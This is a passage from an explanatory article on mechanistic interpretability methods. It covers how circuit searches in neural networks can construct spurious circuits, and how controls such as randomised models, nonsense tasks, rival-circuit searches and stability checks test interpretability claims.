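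The number of possible masks is largest when the mask keeps half of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues found the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70%. When they widened the network but held the number of kept weights constant, accuracy rose because the search had more weights to choose from. Two candidate sets of equal size may therefore differ in score just because one came from a larger network, and a size-matched random baseline would not reveal this if random masks scored at chance in both networks.

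Similar searches work for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built each layer of a translation model by applying a different mask to the same random weight matrix. On the IWSLT14 benchmark, the model scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. With pretrained word embeddings, it scored 34.14, which is 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

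The untrained network could not classify digits, so no set of its weights can have been responsible for that ability. The search created the ability by deleting particular weights. The masked digit classifier would still pass the usual checks for a circuit, because it does the task on its own, generalises to held-out images, and outscores random masks of the same size by 85 points.

This is most worrying for methods that train a mask over many small components. All these searches chose among individual weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues optimised each mask for 100 passes through the training images. A method that ranks connections once by their gradients, or chooses among a few hundred heads, is much less able to build something new. The results also come from untrained models, so they don't show whether a search would do the same in a trained one.

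### A circuit for a nonsense task

A replication of work by Gao and colleagues (2025) addressed that question. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then learned masks that prune these models down to circuits for narrow tasks. They found that these circuits were smaller and easier to understand than those from ordinary models. The replication mostly confirmed the difference in size. The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched what the unpruned models were doing.

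In one task, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "when Rita went to the park," and should continue with "she". The names were the ten most common in the training stories, five male and five female. Pruning found circuits of about 10 nodes for this task, where a node is a single number inside the model, such as one neuron's output.

The researcher then changed the correct next word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The full model had no reason to follow this rule, so there was no circuit for pruning to find. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the new answers more than 95% of the time.

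The real task needed only a third as many nodes, so its circuit probably reflects something in the model. But a 30-node circuit for some other task would be unconvincing, because the search can build one that size for a rule the model doesn't follow. The 30-node result is a kind of baseline, but it comes from a single nonsense task, and a proper comparison would use many.

The nonsense task also left the search something to find, because the model already distinguished male names from female ones. The search only had to connect this distinction to two odd words, "is" and "when". Assigning those words to the ten names at random would have removed that help and might have required a larger circuit.

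A second experiment used prompts with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person named. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit can succeed on them either by finding the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two methods disagree when both names have the same gender.

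The full model got 89% of mixed-pair prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts right, so it can't have relied on the second method. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the required loss on mixed pairs. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs.

Revealing this problem required a new kind of prompt, on which the possible mechanisms produce different outputs. More prompts of the original kind would not have revealed it, because both methods work on them. A single pruning run could also have missed it, since some runs found circuits that generalised well.

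Some nodes changed roles after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because the values the head passed on were large only for names. In another circuit, a node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.

### How a pruned model can cheat

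One reason for the small circuits is layer normalisation, which divides the model's activations by their overall size. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each push the residual stream by 0.3 towards the right word, for a total of 3, and the residual stream's overall size is 10. After the final normalisation, the push is 3/10 = 0.3.

Now suppose a circuit keeps two of the ten nodes and removes nearly everything else. Its push is only 0.6, but the overall size may have fallen to 1, so the push after normalisation is 0.6. The two nodes appear twice as effective as all ten because the model divides by a smaller number.

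The researcher tested this by saving the full model's divisors and using them in the pruned model. In the example, the push would then be 0.6/10 = 0.06, and the circuit would need many more nodes to give a confident answer. The real circuits became much larger at the same loss. But the change improved generalisation to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models and worsened it in the smaller one, so normalisation is only part of the explanation.

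The researcher used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. With mean ablation, the simple pronoun task needed around 100 nodes instead of 10, but the researcher later thought those larger circuits might have been more faithful.

Other researchers who commented on the replication suggested a more general cause. In a large network, a search can choose which nodes to ablate so that the side effects of removing them cancel out and leave the right answer. An ordinary keep-only test can't detect this because it ablates every node outside the kept set at once, which is the same condition the search optimised for.

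The commenters proposed ablating only some of the nodes outside the circuit each time, chosen either at random or by an adversary that tries to make the circuit fail. A circuit that really does the task should work whichever of these nodes are ablated. If its success depends on a lucky cancellation, restoring some of the ablated nodes should make it fail. An unrestricted adversary can break even a good circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenters make it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts.

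This test would automatically reject the nonsense circuit, because the adversary could ablate nothing. That restores the full model, which continues with "he" or "she". The commenters also expect the method to remove the need for fixed divisors. They have used adversarial ablations to train a related method that breaks a model's weights into parts, but the replication didn't apply them to its circuits.

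### Rerunning a method on a randomised model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The test works for any method that produces an explanation and a score:

1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the method on the trained model and record the score.
3. Give a copy of the model new random weights.
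4. Run the whole method again on this copy, including any search, and record the new score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and rank the original score among the random ones.

Step 4 makes this a search-matched control. If a researcher instead scored the same components that were found in the trained model in each random copy, the search would have run only on the trained model, and the comparison would be unfair again.

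The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Each experiment used 100 randomised models. In the first, the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised models.

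A random model can give such good results because its activations still depend on the words in the input, and the words in a review reveal a lot about its sentiment. Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for the claim that a trained model has learned to represent sentiment.

In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised models. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

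The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m represents where places are, using a probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for place names. This time the randomised models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

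Keeping the embeddings is one of several milder randomisations. They preserve more of the trained model, so each one tests a narrower claim.

| What the researcher changes | What a higher score in the original supports |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training matters at all |
| Every layer except the embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers | The result depends on what that block learned |
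| A random rotation of the activations | Individual neurons matter, as well as the overall geometry |
| An earlier training checkpoint in place of the final model | The result depends on later training |
| Shuffled labels | The method is not just fitting arbitrary labels |

The right randomisation depends on the method. A rotation mixes all the neurons in a layer but preserves distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe would do just as well afterwards. The rotation would be useless as a control for such a probe, but it could be a good one for the claim that particular neurons carry a concept. According to the paper, several of these controls take little compute, since rotating activations or resetting a block requires no retraining.

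All three experiments used probes. Circuits are harder to test this way because a random model may behave almost the same on a task whether or not its components are ablated, which makes F as unstable as it was for single exam questions. A researcher could instead score the circuit against the right answers, as the studies of masks did, but would then have to score the trained model's circuit the same way.

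*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls eliminating these false discoveries "a low bar". A method may do better on a trained model than on random ones and still return one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. The paper therefore also recommends stating how uncertain an explanation is and which alternatives remain.

### Small networks and sparse autoencoders

Networks small enough for every circuit to be checked can contain perfect circuits even when untrained. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute logical functions of two inputs, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They tested each circuit by running it as a separate network. One trained XOR network had 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

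Méloux and colleagues also looked at untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute one of these functions. Such networks can arise by chance because two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so only 16 functions are possible. They again found several explanations in the same network, though they give no count for these cases.

The random networks did compute the function, so these explanations aren't false discoveries in the same sense as the nonsense circuit. But they show that a perfect circuit is no evidence that training built a mechanism. Training for longer didn't resolve the ambiguity either. The number of perfect circuits stayed about the same down to a loss of 0.000001, except in networks that stopped at a high loss of 0.1.

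Larger models require other measures. Many researchers now build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept. If the features don't reflect what the model learned, a circuit made from them is hard to trust.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They used three kinds of randomisation:

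- new random weights everywhere, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model's own weights from before training.

As a further control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues measured how easy the features were to interpret by having a language model describe each one from passages that activated it, then use the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one.

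The noise control shows that the measure can give a low score. The measure fails to separate trained from random models because random models also have features that are easy to describe. One feature in a randomised model was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks", whereas a feature in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development.

Heap and colleagues did detect this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, whereas in the randomised models features stayed concentrated on one or a few words throughout. The problem was therefore with the usual score, and Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find real learned features in trained models.

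A random transformer still does some computation. It may preserve patterns already in the text, or even make them easier to separate, and an autoencoder could describe those patterns correctly. On several measures, the randomised versions that kept the trained weights' mean and variance were closer to the trained model than the untrained model was, so a comparison with untrained weights alone would have made the trained model look more distinctive.

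*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline froze the features' directions at their random starting values. Another let the directions move from those values by at most about 37 degrees. The third froze the random weights that determine which inputs tend to activate each feature. In each baseline, the rest of the autoencoder was trained.

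| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of interpretation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The two studies test different claims. In the study by Heap and colleagues, similar scores mean that the measure doesn't depend much on what the language model learned. In this study, similar scores mean that the measure doesn't depend much on whether the autoencoder learned the right features. An autoencoder could pass either check and fail the other.

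Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, despite explaining 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. Because the true features were known, this is more direct evidence that an autoencoder can score well with the wrong features, though the artificial data may be easier or harder than a real model's activations.

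### When a randomised model is the right comparison

A reasonable objection is that a random model has little to do with the original question. If a researcher says that five heads in GPT-2 small matter more for a task than its other heads, the obvious comparison is with those other heads. Results from a model with different weights can't show how important the other heads in GPT-2 small are.

Random sets of heads from the trained model are the right control for that claim, as long as the researcher chose the heads being tested in advance, for example because of an earlier study. The control then has no search to repeat. Removal tests need random sets from the trained model either way, because a model with random weights has no ability to lose.

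A claim that training produced a mechanism has to be tested against a model without that training. Random sets of components from the trained model can't provide this control, because their weights come from the same training. A fully randomised model is the weakest version of the control, and an early checkpoint or a randomised model that keeps its trained embeddings is often more informative.

When a search chose the components, the researcher also needs to know whether it could have assembled them from unrelated parts of the trained model. Running the search on a random model may underestimate this risk. The nonsense circuit worked because the trained model already distinguished male from female names, and a random model would have had fewer useful parts for the search to combine. Running the search on a nonsense task in the trained model is a closer comparison, as long as the task has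 the same inputs and the same kind of answers as the real one.

Suppose a pruning method finds a circuit that answers 90% of prompts correctly. Random sets of the same size get 2%, the same search on a randomised model gets 30%, and the same search on the trained model gets 75% for nonsense tasks, whose rules the model doesn't follow. The circuit beats random sets by 88 points but beats the nonsense-task result by only 15. Its 60-point lead over the randomised model shows that training helped, but some of that help would have been available for any task. A researcher who ran only one of these controls could call the circuit outstanding or barely better than an artefact, depending on which control they chose.

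## Equal-sized rivals found by search

To test whether a circuit is the only one for its task, researchers can search the same trained model for a second set of components that is about the same size and does the task equally well, while steering the search away from the first set. Running a search on a nonsense task doesn't test this. It shows how much the method can construct when there is no real circuit to find.

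### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the Chen and colleagues who studied safety neurons) ran this kind of search on GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method, DiscoGP, learns a mask over the edges. Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability of keeping that edge. The method searches for a small set of edges that can do the task and without which the rest of the model fails.

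For the second search, they added a penalty for reusing edges from the first set:

overlap penalty = (sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in the first set) / (number of edges in the model)

The search minimizes this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, along with its other errors. It can still reuse an old edge if the edge helps enough with the task.

On the IOI task, this gave two sets of edges that each reached 100% accuracy when all other edges carried zeros. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

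| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the set alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the set | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets share 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges they contain between them, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two uniform random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an IoU of 1.9%, so the real overlap is about twice the chance level. Some excess is expected between connected circuits.

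Two ordinary searches from different random starting points also reached 100% accuracy, and their sets had an IoU of only 18.5%, so the penalty was not the main reason the sets differed. On eight other tasks, the penalised pairs had IoUs of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies of 91% to 100%.

Sets A and B overlap much more when compared by heads and MLP blocks than by edges. Set A uses 67.7% of the heads and MLP blocks and set B uses 73.0%, with an IoU of 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random selections of those sizes. So A and B mostly connect the same components in different ways. This makes them rivals for a claim about which connections matter, but it doesn't show that two separate groups of heads can do the task.

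The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the rest of the model, yet accuracy drops to 46.2%. If B could do the task regardless of what else was running, the model should still have worked without A. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Running B alone without the shared edges would show which explanation is right.

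### Twenty sets and a core of three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. The sets averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one set, only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all 20. They interpret this small overlap as evidence against a single underlying mechanism.

This number should be compared with a baseline, because the share of edges common to all the sets can shrink but not grow as more sets are added. Twenty uniform random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real sets. The searches therefore found the same edges far more often than expected by chance.

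The 11 common edges reached over 90% accuracy on their own. By testing smaller and smaller subsets of them, the team found three edges that still scored 86.7%:

1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the value input of a head in the eleventh layer
3. from that head to the output.

A head's value input determines what it copies from words, and its other inputs determine which words it attends to. With those other inputs at zero, the head attends equally to all the words so far and averages what it copies from them. One name appears twice in the prompt and the other once, so these three edges probably solve the task by counting names. If so, we can learn little from their score about how the full model picks the right name.

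Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The route through the three edges can't explain this pattern, because removing one edge already blocks it. Removing a second edge must lower accuracy by affecting other routes that use the same edges.

All three edges together were much harder to replace. Deleting them from the sets found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that excluded them found no set above 80%. Chen and colleagues then split IOI into two kinds of prompt. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop", either Tom gives something and the answer is Anna, the first name, or Anna gives something and the answer is Tom, the second. Separate searches on each kind found small, accurate sets without the three edges, and the researchers concluded that no edge is indispensable.

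But splitting the task makes it easier, because a set can answer every prompt of the first kind correctly by always outputting the first name, without using information about who gives what to whom. The failed search on the mixed prompts is more relevant to the original claim, and it suggests that these rivals depend on a few shared components.

### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rivals should exist. It assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, whichever other edges are present, so the effect of a set is the sum of its edges' contributions. The argument then has three steps:

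1. Divide the possible outputs into small bins. If there are more sets than bins, at least two sets must land in the same bin and give nearly the same output. For example, ten edges form 120 different sets of three, so if there are only 100 bins, some sets must share one.
2. If a bin contains enough sets, at least two of them have few edges in common.
3. If the full model prefers its answer by some margin, and both sets keep every output score within less than half that margin of the model's, both give the model's answer.

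The assumption that contributions are fixed is an approximation for small changes to the full model, but these circuits leave out 96% of its edges. The argument also ignores layer normalisation, which can make a few nodes look much more effective once the others are removed.

The argument also has a gap between its first and third steps. Two sets in the same bin match each other, but the counting doesn't show that they match the full model, so the proof has to assume that separately. The second step also limits the number of output scores. For sets of 1,158 edges with an IoU of at most 4.1%, the counting works for at most about 40 scores at once, even with only two bins per score, while a test with 100 prompts and two names per prompt has 200 scores. The argument makes rivals plausible, but the real evidence for them comes from experiments.

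The paper's conclusion is more moderate than its title. Chen and colleagues regard the sets as real and causally relevant, but as members of a large family of valid circuits, none of which is "the" mechanism. They also distinguish the sets from backup heads, which take over only when the main heads fail, because they believe the sets are active during normal operation. The experiments don't establish this, because they ran each set with everything else at zero. That shows what the set can do alone, but not whether the full model relies on it.

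### Different edges, same computation

Two sets of edges can also be different samples of one mechanism, which is how *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets its 75 circuits for the five versions of the word-copying task. Edges that the search picked for one version also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised because they contained different edges for rare and common words. A core of edges shared by most of the versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

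Swapping internal activity between rare and common words didn't reveal separate computations either. The same methods did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, where the two rules had different circuits that did different things. The paper concludes that a search draws from a family of interchangeable circuits, so different edges alone are not evidence of different mechanisms.

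The search method can affect which components are found more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different measure of how each component contributes to the output. The two methods' sets of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG's sets for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Low overlap between two successful sets is therefore good evidence against a claim that particular components are unique, but weak evidence that the model solves the task in two ways.

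### Searching again after deleting the circuit

The study of living and non-living nouns seems to contradict the IOI results, even though it also included GPT-2 small. Punzo and colleagues found a circuit that far outperformed random edges, then deleted it and ran EAP-IG again on the rest of the model. They also repeated the search after deleting only the 20 highest-ranked edges. The last two columns give the best faithfulness that the new search reached at any circuit size.

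| Model | F of original circuit | Best F after deleting the whole circuit | Best F after deleting the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

The second search had little chance of success because it could use only the edges left after the top 20 were removed, and removing those had already destroyed nearly all of the full model's faithfulness. The search could do better only by also leaving out edges that hurt performance on the task, so its result adds little to that of the removal test.

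Neither team ran the other's search on its own task, so any explanation of their conflicting results is inference. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues penalised overlap while Punzo and colleagues banned it. The two IOI sets were free to share 96 edges, and without three important edges, the IOI search failed on the mixed prompts too. One of those three, from the input to the first MLP block, also ranks among the most important in the noun study. Both tasks may have many possible circuits that all pass through a few vital edges, in which case the two studies agree more than they seem to.

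The search methods also differ. EAP-IG scores each edge once, and three runs on different samples of the noun prompts gave circuits with IoUs of 0.8 to 1.0. DiscoGP adjusts all the edges together, so it is better at finding unusual combinations that work, but also more likely to assemble a set that the full model doesn't use.

The ablation method may be another reason, since the noun study used resampling and the IOI study used zeros. Chen and colleagues have some evidence on this. They ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI, changing the order in which it examined the heads. With resampling, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run.

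The success criterion may matter just as much, because fewer rival sets can meet a stricter one. An IOI set only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, whereas a noun circuit had to reproduce the size of the model's preference between two large groups of nouns. Chen and colleagues varied the criterion in Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask. When the circuits only had to get the IOI answer right, the lowest IoU between any two was 0.064. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, it was 0.34.

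Finally, the tasks may differ. GPT-2 small has known backup heads for IOI, while the noun task depends on a single verb, whose meaning may have to enter through a few particular edges. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the overlap-penalised search on the noun prompts, first with resampling and then with zeros. Punzo and colleagues warn that a backup might exist, but that finding it might require a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

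### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Ranking close rivals also requires a score that reliably favours the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four tasks in trained language models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion. They ran four search methods 30 times on each task and made all the circuits for a task the same size.

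They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method on faithfulness and behaviour. Faithfulness measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. Behaviour measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts or, for greater-than, how often it gave a correct answer. Both tests used resample ablation. A pair counts as misranked if the more faithful circuit has the worse behaviour.

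| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

A coin toss would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if some tie, so ranking by faithfulness is informative but produces many errors. Most of these errors are small. With 100 test prompts, one changed answer can shift a score by up to one point, so some of the rankings might reverse again on other prompts.

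The two measures can also rank circuits differently. Suppose circuit A always gives the model's answer but is less confident, while circuit B closely matches the model's confidence but changes two answers out of 100. Faithfulness may rank B above A, although A scores higher on behaviour. Whether that is an error depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain.

Misranking also occurred without any search. Geng and colleagues took known circuits and swapped some of their components for the same number from outside. With resampling ablation, 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs were misranked, depending on the task. Zero ablation usually made misranking worse. On the greater-than task, faithfulness measured with zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 points worse on average, a gap much too large to be explained by the choice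 of prompts.

The proposed cause is context distortion, the paper's term for how ablating the parts outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Suppose circuit A contains a head that needs a supporting signal from elsewhere in the model, and circuit B has no such head. Setting the signal to zero may disable A's head, while replacing it with a signal from another prompt may give the head a close enough input to work. The ranking of A and B then depends on the ablation method.

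To test this, the team selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and whose behaviour differed by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the normal model. For 96 of the 100 pairs, some choice of signals corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections, typically 17 connections, was enough.

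The replaced signals therefore contribute to the problem, but the figure of 96 also came from a search, with up to 50 attempts per pair. A search-matched control would run the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If the search reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would mostly show that close rankings are easy to reverse.

These errors usually don't matter in a comparison with random circuits. When a circuit has F = 0.86 and random sets of the same size have F = 0, a slightly distorted score is unlikely to reverse the order. But if a candidate has F = 0.87 and a rival has 0.85, the difference doesn't show that the candidate is special. Researchers would also need to compare the circuits' answers on new prompts and repeat the test with another kind of ablation. Logit difference and probability difference misranked about as many pairs (16.4% and 17.6%)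 as the main measure (18.0%), so changing the formula isn't enough.

### How much the circuit depends on the data

Some rivals turn up without a deliberate search when the researcher uses different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in three small models. In the main experiment, they sampled 100 datasets from the original with replacement and found a circuit for each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

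| Change to the data | Average IoU between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones does. A dataset drawn with repeats contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so each search runs on a less varied set.

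The instability starts with the scores of individual edges. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. As a result, edges near the cut-off can move in or out of the circuit when the prompts change.

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. In one model, a greater-than circuit had an IoU of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit from seven versions of the method. Size explains part of this low overlap, since two circuits with 10 and 28 edges cannot have an IoU above 0.36. Many of the circuits were also tiny and inaccurate. The IOI circuits in the same model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability may be weak evidence about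 larger circuits that work well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This is strict for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that differ by one edge share five of seven distinct edges, so their IoU is 0.71. They also warn that an unstable result doesn't prove that a model has several valid circuits, because more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

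### Keeping only the stable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use this variation to decide which parts to keep. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge or neuron enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%. If the search omits it in a large enough share of the runs, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it and leaves it out of the circuit.

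The votes also provide a guarantee. With deletion probability p and voting threshold τ, these decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. To cover ten changes at the same threshold, the method would need to delete about 94% of the examples in each run, which requires a large dataset. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the votes from a finite number of runs.

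In GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits, each at the size where it reached its highest accuracy. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. On prompts unlike those used in the search, the certified circuit for the harder IOI task scored 91%, against 85% for the ordinary one. The team chose the best deletion rate and threshold for each task, which probably makes the certified circuits look somewhat better than they are.

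The improvement suggests that many unstable edges are unnecessary. But other circuits may work even if a search is guaranteed to return the same one. A different search method could find a rival with an equally strong certificate. Voting could even hide rivals. If a search selected one route in 60% of the runs and an equally good alternative in the other 40%, neither would reach the 95% threshold, so the certified circuit would omit both.
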